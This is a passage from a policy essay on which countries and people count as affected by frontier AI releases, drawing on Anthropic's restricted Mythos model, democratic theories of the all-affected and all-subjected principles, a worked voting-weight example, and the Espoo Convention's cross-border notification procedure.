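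A firm might plausibly try to favour democratic governments. In its April announcement, Anthropic called the security of critical infrastructure a priority for democratic countries and argued that the US and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Such a firm would first need a list of democracies. The best-known indices of democracy disagree about how to classify India, which is on the reported June list. The firm would also need a rule for an allied democracy whose government starts to ignore its courts, and would have to apply it while people still disagreed about what was happening.

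Some countries have two rival governments. Supplying the model to one helps it against the other, and supplying neither may favour whichever is already stronger. If several small democracies had the model, a powerful autocracy might threaten them to get it. Foreign ministries struggle with decisions like these, and a company's staff have no mandate to make them and usually lack the training.

Favouring democratic governments also does little for people who live under other kinds of government. A patient in an autocracy is just as exposed when criminals attack her hospital. But an autocracy could force the hospital to hand over its access to the model, then use the model for spying. A trusted organisation could reduce this problem by scanning the hospital's software and sending it the repairs, so that nobody there needs the model. This might be more useful than access in many democracies too,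 because Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

A firm could choose the defenders of the most important systems instead of judging governments, but even this technical criterion would end up ranking countries. Anthropic came close to this approach in June, when it chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to do the most good with limited access. But fewer than twenty countries have 100 million inhabitants, so the operator of a national power grid in Ghana or Portugal would be unlikely to qualify on that measure.

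There was a good reason not to release Mythos to everyone, since it would have helped criminals as well as defenders, but few of those excluded wanted a general release. European finance ministers wanted their banks to be able to check their systems, as JPMorganChase could. Preventing misuse does require limiting the number of users, because each additional user is another place from which the model could leak, but it does not explain why nearly all of the first users were American.

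Familiarity may partly explain Anthropic's choices. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that the company might have wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He described the British institute as proven and the EU's AI Office as an unknown quantity. That is a fair reason to choose one evaluator over another, but it is less relevant to a bank that wants to scan its own code.

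The need for speed is a stronger defense. If rivals were 6 to 12 months behind, a firm that waited for governments to agree on a list would have lost much of the time available for repairs. Brussels and Anthropic took more than three months after the first offer to settle access for a single agency, ENISA, partly because they could not agree on the type and scope. But the need for speed justifies a hurried first list much better than it justifies the same pattern two months later. The firm could also have published its criteria and an address for applications in very little time.

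No public body was ready to decide. The G7 had only begun to discuss a framework, and the EU had not used its power under the AI Act to designate Mythos a systemic risk. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent third-party body might eventually be best placed to do such work. The legitimacy objection is therefore a weak criticism of what Anthropic did in the first few weeks, but a much stronger reason not to let the arrangement become permanent.

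The same objection applies if the host state decides. The Commerce Department answers to American politicians and courts, and a Belgian or Kenyan has no vote for either. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said in May that Europe cannot claim strategic autonomy if Washington decides which models it may see. Anthropic complained in June that the government had not followed a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic wanted a statutory process, which a company cannot provide, but a bank excluded from Glasswing could have made much the same complaint.

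### What the excluded could claim, before and after 12 June

Before the directive, excluded states dealt mainly with Anthropic, and the European Commission did fairly well. It said it received "extensive information" about the model's risks. Anthropic also listened to its views, and the offer to ENISA suggests that this made a difference. But the Commission represents a market of some 450 million people and has regulatory powers that Anthropic could not ignore. The known requests came almost entirely from rich countries, though this may partly reflect where journalists were looking.

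No foreign state had a recognised claim to a say in who got access, or any remedy if it was refused. Anthropic could decide whom to meet and what to tell them. When a European Parliament committee held a meeting on AI safety in May, the company's officials could not attend at short notice. According to IAPP, the company did appear before members of the Parliament in July, but sent someone other than the head of public policy they had asked for.

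Excluded states had even less standing before the US government. They apparently had no warning of the directive. Britain made its case, but if the Telegraph's source was right, its plea had no chance. The controls ended after Anthropic built a new safeguard and made commitments to the US government. Foreign users benefited from this settlement, though their own governments were not parties to it. In the only known legal challenge, a customer with employees in Canada asked an American court to strike down the order.

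The settlement also widened the gap between what the American government and other governments are told. Anthropic promised to give designated American agencies expanded early access to its most significant new models and to notify them quickly of serious jailbreaks. It made no similar promise to other governments, although it says it wants the arrangement to become a template for global coordination. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that countries would need in a crisis.

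By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1 and that, according to one unnamed source, the British institute did not either. Access to one version evidently does not entitle a state to the next, so an excluded state may have to negotiate again every few months.

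In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. This is fairer than access by invitation, but the company still decides who qualifies, and the US government could overrule it.

The G7 has discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Members would have a more dependable claim to access than anyone outside the United States had in 2026. Chatham House expects talk of such a scheme to increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without. An excluded country might find it harder to gain access than in April, because it would have to persuade a group of governments instead of a company that wants customers.

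## By what principle does someone count as affected?

The founders of the G7's proposed club of trusted partners would choose its members. Countries left outside could ask for a wider vote on who gets in, but somebody would first have to decide which countries take part in that vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that a vote cannot solve it, because each vote on who may vote would require an earlier vote to choose its voters, without end.

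One response is to accept any electorate as long as its members vote fairly. Most scholars reject this because Rhodesia and the Soviet Union would then count as democracies, according to a blogger's 2021 notes on *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, an influential 2007 article by the political theorist Robert Goodin. So theorists look for a principle that does not depend on a vote.

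A woman in Malawi may never have used a frontier model, but a criminal on another continent could use one to break into the old, unpatched software that runs her district hospital. Any principle for identifying affected parties has to settle whether she is one when a developer in California considers releasing that model.

In Bowman's collection *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (2022), David Miller divides the boundary problem into three questions: who belongs to the deciding body, whom its decisions apply to, and what it may decide. The patient's case is hard partly because a company's managers make the decision, it applies to the company's customers, and some of the danger falls on her.

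### From a Roman maxim to a vote for everyone

The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. It goes back to a maxim in the Code of the Roman emperor Justinian that all must approve what touches all alike. This was a rule of private law, as Warren (2024) notes in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, and it entered democratic theory only in recent decades.

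Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, report that many scholars trace the modern version of the principle to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it might give people a say in other countries' elections. A friend in Latin America had told him, half-seriously, that people there should take part in American elections because the results had such profound consequences for their country.

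Dahl applied the principle only to governments. Under his wording, the patient might have a claim on Washington when it licenses or restricts a model, but none on the developer. Many later theorists extend the principle to companies, charities and even individuals. Fung and Gray illustrate why with a novel in which a Texan billionaire cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. The climate improves in some countries and worsens in others, and it would be odd if those harmed had a complaint only when a government was responsible.

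Most electorates are defined by territory. Goodin (2024), in the opening chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, thinks this once made sense, because people who lived close together dealt with one another more often, more deeply and on more matters than with strangers. In Japan just before Commodore Perry's arrival, almost any principle would have picked out the same people, since Japanese decisions barely affected anyone abroad. But geography was always a proxy for people's interest in what others do, and it is now a poor proxy.

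Goodin's 2007 article uses the example of a country's fishing quota, which binds only that country's fishermen but affects all fishermen. He therefore thinks interests are a better guide than legal obligation to who should have a say. He then asks what it means for a decision to affect someone.

The natural reading is that people count if the decision actually changes their situation, but then no one can know who is entitled to vote until the decision has been made. Suppose a developer must choose between releasing a model to everyone and restricting it to selected firms. A general release would help criminals attack the Malawian hospital, while a restricted one would leave a Portuguese bank without a tool it needs. If only those actually affected may vote, the patient has a vote if the outcome is general release, and the bank has one if it is restriction.

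The obvious fix is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect, so that both the patient and the bank take part. But people also need a say in which options are considered. The developer may never have considered repairing the software of hospitals in poor countries before the release, and leaving that option out may matter to the patient as much as rejecting it would. Almost anything could go on an agenda. Lagerspetz argues that everyone in the world has a possible interest in how people use resources, because any dollar or hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to another.

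Goodin accepts this conclusion and holds that, ideally, almost every person on earth would vote on almost every question, wherever it arose. He agrees that this is unworkable and suggests, as a second best, that a globally agreed body of law could compensate people for the effects of decisions in which they had no vote. The patient could then get compensation after an attack, despite having had no say beforehand. Even that would be an improvement, since Australia has so far received only an apology for the Medicare intrusion.

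Goodin seems right that actual effects are the wrong test. His argument for then including everyone is weaker, because it treats all possibilities alike. There is a real chance that someone will use a new model to attack a hospital, and almost no chance that the developer's budget would otherwise have gone to one particular village in Peru. If we weight each person's possible gain or loss by its likelihood, almost everyone still has some claim on almost every decision, but nearly all these claims are too small to matter. Weighting by likelihood does not fully answer the point about agendas, because whoever chooses the options still influences which risks anyone estimates.

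Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but argues that it undermines the reason people liked the principle. They expected it to show where the boundaries between electorates should lie, and on Goodin's reading there should ideally be none. The principle also does not identify the second-best electorate when the whole world cannot vote on a matter. The next largest group is not necessarily the right one, because whatever made a world vote impractical may count against the smaller group too.

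Goodin also holds that including too many people does no harm. If a decision matters to a thousand people and not at all to a million others, he expects the million to vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote from prejudice, or because they dislike how others live. Even if the million did vote at random, they would typically leave a margin of about a thousand one way or the other, so a unanimous thousand would still lose about one time in six. If the million lean 51 to 49 against them, the margin is 20,000 and the thousand have no chance. In a worldwide ballot on model releases, less affected voters could therefore easily outvote the countries with the weakest defences.

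On the reading that requires actual effects, the patient may not count until somebody has attacked her hospital. On Goodin's reading, she counts from the start, but so does everyone else on earth, so this reading doesn't help a developer decide whom to warn first.

### Counting only the people a rule binds

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone bound by a rule or authority, and to nobody else. In *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, Andrić (2020) formulates one version for single decisions, under which a person should have a right to take part if and only if she is subject to the decision.

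This principle played a larger part in the actual extension of the vote. Lagerspetz gives the example of Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The reasoning is that a state may force people to obey its laws only if they have had some part in making them. Being bound also brings burdens, such as taxes, and even Warren, who rejects the principle, grants that these help to justify a vote. The principle is also practical, because a state usually knows whom its laws will bind before it makes them, so it can draw up the electoral roll in advance.

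The usual understanding excludes the patient, because neither American law nor the developer's policy requires her to do anything. Her danger comes from a criminal, and she would be in just as much danger if nobody had any authority over her.

A version based on coercion might include a few more foreigners. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh has argued that a state's borders subject outsiders as well as citizens to its power, so the state owes outsiders a vote on those borders. *The Proper Scope of the All-Subjected Principle* (Inoue 2024) defends the same conclusion with a different argument. The export control directive of June 2026 worked rather like a border for foreign users, and an engineer at a German bank might claim that the American state had used its power to keep her out. But that claim already strains the principle, because Lutnick sent his order to Anthropic and did not command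 the engineer to do anything. The argument also gives no standing to a patient who never tried to use the model.

Goodin's 2024 chapter shows another way the principle can apply to people abroad. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners for some acts committed anywhere, such as counterfeiting the state's currency or planning terrorism. If such a law binds everyone in the world, everyone should have a vote on it. Suppose the United States made it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to attack American hospitals with a frontier model. The patient would get a say on that law, but she would still have no say on the release of a model that criminals could use to attack her own hospital.

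Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best account of what it means to be subject to a law has serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, since being bound by a law is one way a decision can affect a person. Warren objects that the all-subjected principle makes democratising the state the main task, when even powerful states no longer control many of the things that matter to their citizens.

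That complaint is particularly strong for frontier AI, where companies make most of the decisions. The all-subjected principle is still a reasonable guide to who should elect the American Congress, but it is much less plausible as a guide to whom a developer should warn, because a warning is useful to people in danger whether or not anyone has authority over them.

### Vital interests and the power to threaten them

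Warren keeps the all-affected principle but narrows the interests that count to self-development (the growth of a person's capabilities) and self-determination (the chance to govern one's own life and to share in governing the conditions one has in common with others). Food, shelter, education and security matter for these, whereas missing a new film because the cinema is full does not. Warren lists healthcare among the supports for self-development, so the patient counts if an attack on her hospital is a significant threat. But he does not say how likely a loss must be to be significant.

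Warren's version also deals well with an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The choice of spouse affects them all, but it would be absurd to give them a vote on it. Warren replies that choosing whom to marry is an essential part of governing one's own life, and other people's preferences may not override it. A developer could hardly use this reply to exclude outsiders from its release decisions, because Warren treats individuals as the relevant moral units, and releasing a product is not that kind of personal choice.

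Warren also thinks people can have a say in ways other than voting, such as public argument, protest, legal standing, representation by an advocacy group, or the ability to leave. Where nobody is responsible for an important effect, he sees reason to create a body that would be, and he cites the Paris climate agreement as a step of this kind.

Gould (2024) argues in *Taming Economic Power* that people should have input into a decision when it could seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. She adds that the deciders must hear from these people directly, since imagining their needs from a distance is not enough. This input ranges from forums to full participation rights, and she would grant full rights where outsiders stand to be affected more than the deciders. The patient qualifies if the threat to her hospital is serious enough, since basic rights protect the conditions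 of life. Whether the patient gets a hearing or a vote would then depend on how much the release matters to her compared with everyone else.

Other theorists start from the power that institutions already hold. Terry Macdonald looks at those that govern parts of people's lives, including corporations, charities and markets, and asks how to include the people they affect. This makes the principle easier to apply, because researchers can study what an existing institution does and to whom. Project Glasswing is a good example, since Anthropic was deciding which organisations could search their own systems first.

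Macdonald also takes a broad view of political action, in which people shape an institution by complying or stalling, and by giving or withholding money and attention. On this account the patient counts as affected, because the developer's decisions change how safe her hospital is. But she has no subscription to cancel and no labour to withdraw, so she would need a formal channel more than a customer does. The account is weaker where no institution has yet taken on a problem, because it is unclear what the patient should be included in. Warren's readiness to create new bodies is an advantage in such cases.

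Sean Gray, whose view he and Fung summarise, looks at the relationships behind decisions. He holds that people should have enough influence to defend their vital interests against domination by those who have power over them. The patient qualifies fairly easily, because a developer that can expose her hospital to attack has power over her even in years when it chooses to be careful. But large companies and states have some power of this kind over nearly everyone, so Gray's version still needs a way to tell strong claims from weak ones.

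### A say in proportion to the stake

One way to do that is to give people more say the more they have at stake. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends a strict form of this, in which the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests compared with other people's, regardless of what votes she has elsewhere.

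Angell and Huseby imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With one vote each, every proposal fails by two to one, and everybody loses on the thing that matters most to them. If the person with the most at stake has more than half the voting weight on each proposal, all three pass. They argue that people then have more control over their own lives, which is the usual reason for giving them a say.

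They also take up an argument by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey. Equal votes seem respectful when people have roughly equal stakes, as they do in deciding how to organise a country. But when stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who hardly care overrule those who care a great deal, and it is hard to see how that respects the people who are overruled.

Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose a more egalitarian rule, in which everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. This prevents people with many interests from accumulating votes. But a Malawian may depend heavily on American technology, European trade rules and Chinese loans as well as her own government, and would have to divide her votes among all of them, while an American could concentrate hers at home. Angell and Huseby's rule seems fairer to people in dependent countries, because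 being affected by many foreign decisions doesn't reduce their say in each one.

Under the proportional rule, the patient counts as affected, though her own weight is tiny. The people who rely on badly defended hospitals could together have a lot of weight.

The UN climate convention has moved a little in this direction by giving some highly affected groups observer constituencies and agenda items of their own, as Sharman (2025) describes in *Recognising differentiated affectedness within a global demos*. She argues that treating everyone on earth equally overlooks large differences in exposure and power, and that the convention should strive for proportionality even if exact measurement is impossible. As observers, these groups can speak but not vote, so in practice they still have no share in the decision.

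### Limits, thresholds and unequal votes

Critics object that any version of the all-affected principle has no natural limit, and that as the group grows, each member's influence shrinks until it hardly matters. They also argue that some matters should stay private, including parts of how a business runs. Warren answers that the absurd results come from assuming that every effect, however small, earns an equal vote. If trivial effects earn nothing and many serious ones earn a hearing instead of a vote, the principle does not require a world parliament to approve each model. The privacy objection is reasonable for a firm's salaries or choice of programming language, but less convincing for a security test that can reach other people's computers.

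Another objection is that nobody can say where a serious effect begins. Gould's reference to basic rights helps identify which kinds of harm count, but not how likely a harm must be. A hospital failure violates a basic right whether its chance is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Any cut-off will treat people just above and just below it very differently. Proportional weights avoid this jump, but they require someone to assess even the smallest claims, which would be slow and expensive.

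A sensible compromise would vary the cut-off with the grade of standing. Publishing a warning takes few resources and can help millions of people at once, so even a small risk should entitle someone to one. Seats and vetoes are scarce and can be used to block others, so they should require a greater risk. The chapter *Who Should Decide?* (2024) concludes that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle can solve the boundary problem in every case. This conclusion is easier to accept if standing can take forms other than a vote.

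Stakes are also partly subjective. Some people will be outraged by a model they will never encounter, and others will ignore a serious danger to their water supply. Lagerspetz points out that counting every felt harm would give power to busybodies, such as a man who feels injured by his neighbours' private lives. But letting experts decide what is good for people risks paternalism. Gould adds that someone has to decide who is affected, and that powerful groups may use that decision to keep things as they are.

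Sharman proposes letting the parties argue openly about their stakes and revise the result as they learn more. The problem remains, but it is less severe for some frontier risks than for others. Most people will agree that a closed emergency ward is a serious loss, but they may disagree about how chatbots affect a national culture. Finding and counting the people exposed is a practical problem with its own methods.

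The objection to unequal votes is the most serious politically. Warren finds the logic of Brighouse and Fleurbaey compelling but thinks no public would accept their conclusion. People see an equal vote as recognition of their equal worth, and many would regard a weighted vote as second-class citizenship. He would therefore keep equal votes within states and give people other kinds of influence in proportion to their stakes. Parents, for example, already have more say than their neighbours in how a school is run, through parent-teacher associations, without anyone losing a vote.

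Weighting by stake might also favour the rich. A shareholder could gain a billion dollars from a model's release, and a patient in Malawi is unlikely to have as much money at stake. Angell and Huseby reply that the strength of an interest does not correspond to the amount of money involved, and that control over one's life matters more to people who have little of it. Their reply works only if the people who measure stakes do not measure them in dollars, and a developer estimating the costs and benefits of a release might well use dollars.

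*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* raises a more basic objection, that theorists who use the principle to support global democracy have not said clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. If the wrong in the patient's case is that criminals can shut down her hospital, secure software would fix it and she would not need a say. The claim that exposure to risk is a reason to give people a say, as well as to protect them, needs its own argument. Even without one, the principle can serve the modest purpose that Fung and Gray compare to a tripwire, which is to prompt an investigation when a decision threatens people who have no influence over it.

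### A worked example with three groups

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer is considering whether to release a model that would expose three groups of people to a risk of serious loss, such as a hospital failing when they need it. Group A is 300 million people in the host state. Group B is 50 million users in an allied state. Group C is 100 million people elsewhere who do not use the model and whose institutions have weak defences.

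The chance of serious loss is 1 in 10,000 for each person in A and B, and 5 in 10,000 for each person in C. Multiplying by the size of each group gives expected losses of 30,000 people in A, 5,000 in B and 50,000 in C, or 85,000 in all. The influence of each group, in per cent, depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 67 | 11 | 22 |
| Weight by expected loss | 35 | 6 | 59 |
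| Equal votes above a threshold of 2 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| All-subjected principle, for a law of the host state | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Group A can approve the release over everyone else's objections if votes are equal, but group C can block it alone if votes are weighted by expected loss. On Goodin's expansive reading, the rest of the world would also vote, and the three groups together would have less than 6% of the votes.

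The threshold picks out the people in most danger, but it excludes A and B, who would suffer 41% of the expected losses. The all-subjected principle gives all the votes to A and none to C, the group that would suffer most. If we treat the developer's terms of service as a kind of authority, B's users gain 14% of the votes, but C still has none.

These results depend on probabilities that nobody knows well. If C's members face a risk of 1 in 10,000, C's weight by expected loss is 22%. That weight rises to 36% at 2 in 10,000, 59% at 5 and 74% at 10, and it passes one half at 3.5. Correcting an estimate of 5 in 10,000 down by just under a third would therefore remove C's majority.

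The threshold is even more sensitive. If the risk in A turns out to be 2 in 10,000 instead of 1, A's share under proportional weights rises from 35% to 52%. Under the threshold, A now qualifies, and because its members outnumber C's by three to one, its share rises from zero to 75%.

If every estimate is ten times too high, correcting them leaves the proportional weights unchanged, because the weights depend only on how the groups compare, but nobody would then reach the threshold. This is an advantage of proportional weights for frontier AI, where experts may find it easier to agree that weak defences make an attack several times more likely than to agree on the probability of an attack.

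The figures should also measure only what the decision changes. Suppose C would face a risk of 4 in 10,000 even without the release, because attackers could use a rival's model. The release then adds only 1 in 10,000, and C's weight falls to 22%, the same as its share of the population. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up with Mythos quickly, so a developer could often argue that its own release adds little risk. Each firm might say this, and C would then have little say over any of them, even though their models together had made it much less safe. It would be better to decide on the firms' releases jointly, or at least to assess their combined risk.

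C's claim to a warning depends much less on accurate estimates of the risk than its claim to a share in the decision does. Whether the risk is 1 or 10 in 10,000, between 10,000 and 100,000 of its people can expect a serious loss, and telling their hospitals what to repair takes little effort. C's share in the decision depends on estimates that A's government and the developer are usually best placed to make, and both would lose influence if they found that C was in greater danger.

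## How can affected parties be identified in practice?

In the example of the three groups, someone had already counted the people in group C and estimated their risk. A developer considering a release has no list of affected people, and a government investigating an intrusion often lacks one too. Before any harm occurs, they can map who is exposed, assess who can defend themselves, and invite people to come forward. Afterwards, they can search a developer's logs, collect victims' reports, and consult incident databases.

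### Before harm

Companies often begin with a stakeholder map. ForHumanity's *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*, a draft guide from a non-profit that writes audit rules for AI, recommends an "onion" diagram. The programmers are near the centre, followed by the rest of the company, its customers and regulators, directly affected consumers, and society at large. The diagram helps a company plan consultations, but it arranges people by how close they are to the design work, so the hospital patient in Malawi would be in the outermost ring with nearly everyone else. The guide also suggests plotting stakeholders by power and interest, which could lead a busy company to give most attention to those with power. Its best advice is to treat any list that a company draws up internally as incomplete and "always open".

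For cyber risk, shared software is a better place to start. If a model can find flaws in an old operating system, everyone who runs that system is exposed, wherever they live. Engineers can scan the internet for machines running a particular version, and some suppliers publish lists of the components in their products. But components are often buried inside other products, so when a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool, became public in December 2021, many organisations did not know whether they were using it. Scans also miss machines that are not directly reachable from the internet, so a scan might find the Malawian hospital's website but not its patient records. They also reveal little about software that an organisation wrote for itself.

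Affected parties can also be identified by estimating how many people depend on each piece of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, hospitals and payment systems. Anthropic did something similar when it chose organisations for Mythos in June, using a measure that favours large countries. A fairer measure would also consider what share of a population would lose the service and whether a substitute exists.

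Dependence on the model itself matters most when a developer might withdraw it. The developer can see which customers use it heavily, but not always who relies on those customers. A clinic may use a translation app without knowing which company's model the app uses.

Exposure alone does not distinguish a large American bank from a district hospital that runs the same software. The assessor also needs to know how quickly each installs security updates, whether anyone monitors the network at night, and whether staff can carry on with paper records. National scores are a poor guide to this. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, rates countries' commitment to cybersecurity on matters such as laws, response teams and training, but a country can do well on these while its rural hospitals have nobody to install updates. Self-assessment is also unreliable, because an organisation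 that does not look for intruders will find few and may conclude that it is safe. A detailed register of badly defended hospitals would be very useful to criminals, so whoever compiles one has to keep most of it secret.

Open calls let parties identify themselves, which can reveal groups that a mapping exercise missed. They work only if people hear about the call, understand the danger and have time to reply. *International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* (2024) reports that aid organisations' complaints procedures sometimes go unused because they require people to read and write in places where many cannot. A call for comments on a model release would probably bring more replies from law firms in Brussels than from nurses in Malawi. The developer should therefore not take silence as evidence that nobody is affected.

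### After harm

A developer's logs can include the commands an agent gave and the addresses it contacted. In the Medicare case, nobody knew about the intrusion until OpenAI searched its logs. But a log usually identifies a machine rather than the people whose records were on it, who may be the ones harmed. A chatbot's log may contain wrong medical advice but not show whether the patient followed it. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no logs for the copies other people run.

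Victims' reports can reveal what a developer has overlooked, as they did when Hugging Face noticed it was under attack. However, victims have to notice the harm and connect it with an AI system, and someone who is refused a loan may never learn that software scored the application.

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, help researchers see patterns. But they rely heavily on news reports, so an incident is less likely to appear if it happened where there are few journalists. They also count events, so a single entry may cover one victim or a hundred.

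Comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of how many cases both have missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. In a hypothetical case, a developer finds 100 intrusions in its logs, victims report 40, and 20 appear in both sets, so the known total is 120. The logs contained half of the intrusions that victims reported. If they also contained half of all intrusions, the true total would be about 200, including about 80 missing from both sources.

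The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, but a victim's report often prompts the developer to search for the same incident. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also omits intrusions that neither source could detect, such as those by copies of an open-weight model against victims who keep no records.

### The Espoo procedure

Environmental lawyers have worked on a similar problem for decades. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty in force since 1997, covers projects in one country that may damage the environment in another. *The right to have your voice heard*, a leaflet by UNECE, the UN body that administers the convention, calls it the "world's most comprehensive treaty" on how countries should notify and consult one another about such projects. UNECE is an interested party, but AI governance has nothing comparable. The convention has 45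 member states, according to *The application of the Espoo Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment* (2016), in the OECD's Nuclear Law Bulletin. Neither the United States nor China is a member.

If a government is considering a new nuclear reactor, the procedure is as follows:

1. It decides whether the reactor is likely to cause significant harm in another country. The treaty lists the types of project that can qualify, including reactors, oil refineries and large dams.
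2. It notifies each state that it thinks may be affected, as early as possible and no later than it informs its own public. The notified state says whether it wants to take part.
3. It shares an assessment that describes the project, the reasonable alternatives, the likely effects, the ways to reduce them, and the gaps in what the experts know. The public in the affected state can comment as well.
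4. The governments consult each other about the alternatives, including not building the reactor, and about measures to reduce the harm.
5. The government planning the reactor takes due account of the assessment and the comments, makes its decision, and sends the other state its reasons.

An affected state therefore has a claim to be told and to be heard, but no veto. The process also depends on its first step, in which a government that may badly want the reactor judges whether its neighbours have reason to worry.

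### When states disagree about who is affected

A state that thinks a neighbour has wrongly left it out can ask for information and discuss the matter. If the two states still disagree, either can put the question to an inquiry commission of independent experts.

Romania did this over the Bystroe Canal, a shipping route that Ukraine was reopening through its part of the Danube Delta. According to *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms*, Ukraine told Romania about the project in 2002 but left out the information the treaty requires, and completed its environmental assessment only after work had begun. Shepherd writes in *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* that Ukraine did not notify Romania at all. Either way, Romania lacked the information it needed to judge the danger.

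In July 2006 the three experts concluded unanimously that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. Dredging would destroy floodplains where fish spawn and birds nest, and the sediment it stirred up would harm fish downstream. But Ukraine had finished the first phase two years earlier, and in December 2007 it decided to continue with the second. The treaty's members found Ukraine in breach in 2008 and issued a formal caution. Full-scale work nevertheless began in 2010, and the caution was still in force in 2021.

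Ukraine eventually passed new laws on environmental assessment and sent Romania a revised plan. Its environment minister later announced that the two countries had settled the dispute, as the Kyiv Independent's *Minister: Ukraine, Romania solve 20-year-old dispute* reports. The inquiry established that Romania was affected, but it could not make Ukraine wait for its findings.

A bad enough accident at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in the west of England, could clearly reach other countries, so the dispute over the plant was about how likely one was. According to The Consultation Institute, a British body that advises on public consultation, the government argued in court that its precautions ruled out such an accident, and the courts dismissed the claim against it. But the treaty's compliance committee found that Britain had failed to notify all the potentially affected states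 in time, according to EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017).

Britain responded politely but conceded nothing. According to an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2018), it asked Ireland in December 2016 whether notification would be useful at that stage, but repeated that it had no duty to consult anyone. In a later letter, the UK government (2017) invited Germany to comment, but still denied any breach and noted that the treaty's members had not endorsed the committee's recommendations on Hinkley.

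A German Green politician had more success complaining to a different body, the committee for the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on the public's right to take part in environmental decisions. The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* reports that the committee found Britain should have notified the German public. Such a route is valuable because a government may not press its citizens' claims.

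Frontier developers could easily reason as Britain did. A firm that trusts its safeguards will conclude that serious harm abroad is unlikely, and therefore that it has nobody to notify. The screening should instead identify who would be harmed if the safeguards failed, and leave the likelihood of failure to later steps. This would mean notifying more people, including some who turn out to be in little danger, but sending a notice takes little effort.

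### Applying the steps to a frontier model

Suppose the United States had a similar procedure in April 2026, and Anthropic was considering a general release of Mythos Preview. The procedure would not cover the release, because Espoo applies to projects that need a public authority's decision and no American agency had to approve this one. Congress would have to require approval or place the duties directly on the developer. The duties would also have to cover risky tests, since the Medicare intrusion happened during one.

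Affected states are also hard to identify because the harm follows no geographic path. For a reactor, experts can study distance, wind and rivers. For Sizewell C, a nuclear power station on the North Sea coast, Britain's Planning Inspectorate identified only one state to notify, the Netherlands. Nobody can trace such a path for a model that helps criminals attack any computer with a particular flaw. The treaty's definition of cross-border impact also leaves out effects of an exclusively global nature, so it might not cover a worldwide failure to control AI. A map of shared software could partly replace the map of winds and rivers, but it would be less complete and would soon be out of date.

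Almost every state could then qualify as an affected party. An American agency could notify more than 190 governments in an afternoon, but it could not seriously consult all of them before a release. A workable system would notify every state and fully consult only those with the most exposure and the weakest defences. States whose hospitals run the same old software, or that share some other problem, could appoint a joint negotiator. States left out of the consultations would need something like Espoo's inquiry commission, but one that had to decide within days.

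Secrecy is a harder problem. The Espoo Convention already lets governments withhold information to protect trade secrets or national security. A government can usually publish the likely path of fallout without making an accident more likely, but telling 190 governments which flaws Mythos can find would help attackers, some of whom work for those governments. The notice could still give the release date, the types of system at risk and the repairs to make first, while the people who maintain the software received the details privately. Someone independent should check what is withheld, because the developer will be tempted to call embarrassing results dangerous.

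Models also change far more often than reactors, which might need a decision on extending their operation only once in a decade or two. Even so, Espoo's members have struggled to decide whether running an old reactor for longer counts as a major change to an existing project, which the convention covers. They set up a working group on the question in 2017, according to the Ecologic Institute, which advises the German government on it. They adopted guidance only after what the Council of the EU calls several years of intensive preparatory work. Complaints accumulated in the meantime, and Mraz (2022), in *Nuclear Power Plants Lifetime Extension*, counts active cases on 55 reactors at 16 sites in 2020.

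AI regulators could not argue over each update in this way, so they would have to decide in advance which changes require a new notice. A developer might have to send one when tests show a large rise in a dangerous ability, when it removes a safeguard, or when it plans to publish the weights. It should compare each version with the last one it gave notice of. If it compared each version only with the one before, many small updates could add up to a dangerous change without triggering a notice.

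Long consultations would also use up the time defenders have before rival models appear. Espoo's notices and its right to challenge an exclusion seem well worth copying for AI, but its slow bilateral talks probably aren't.

### Which harms should testers measure?

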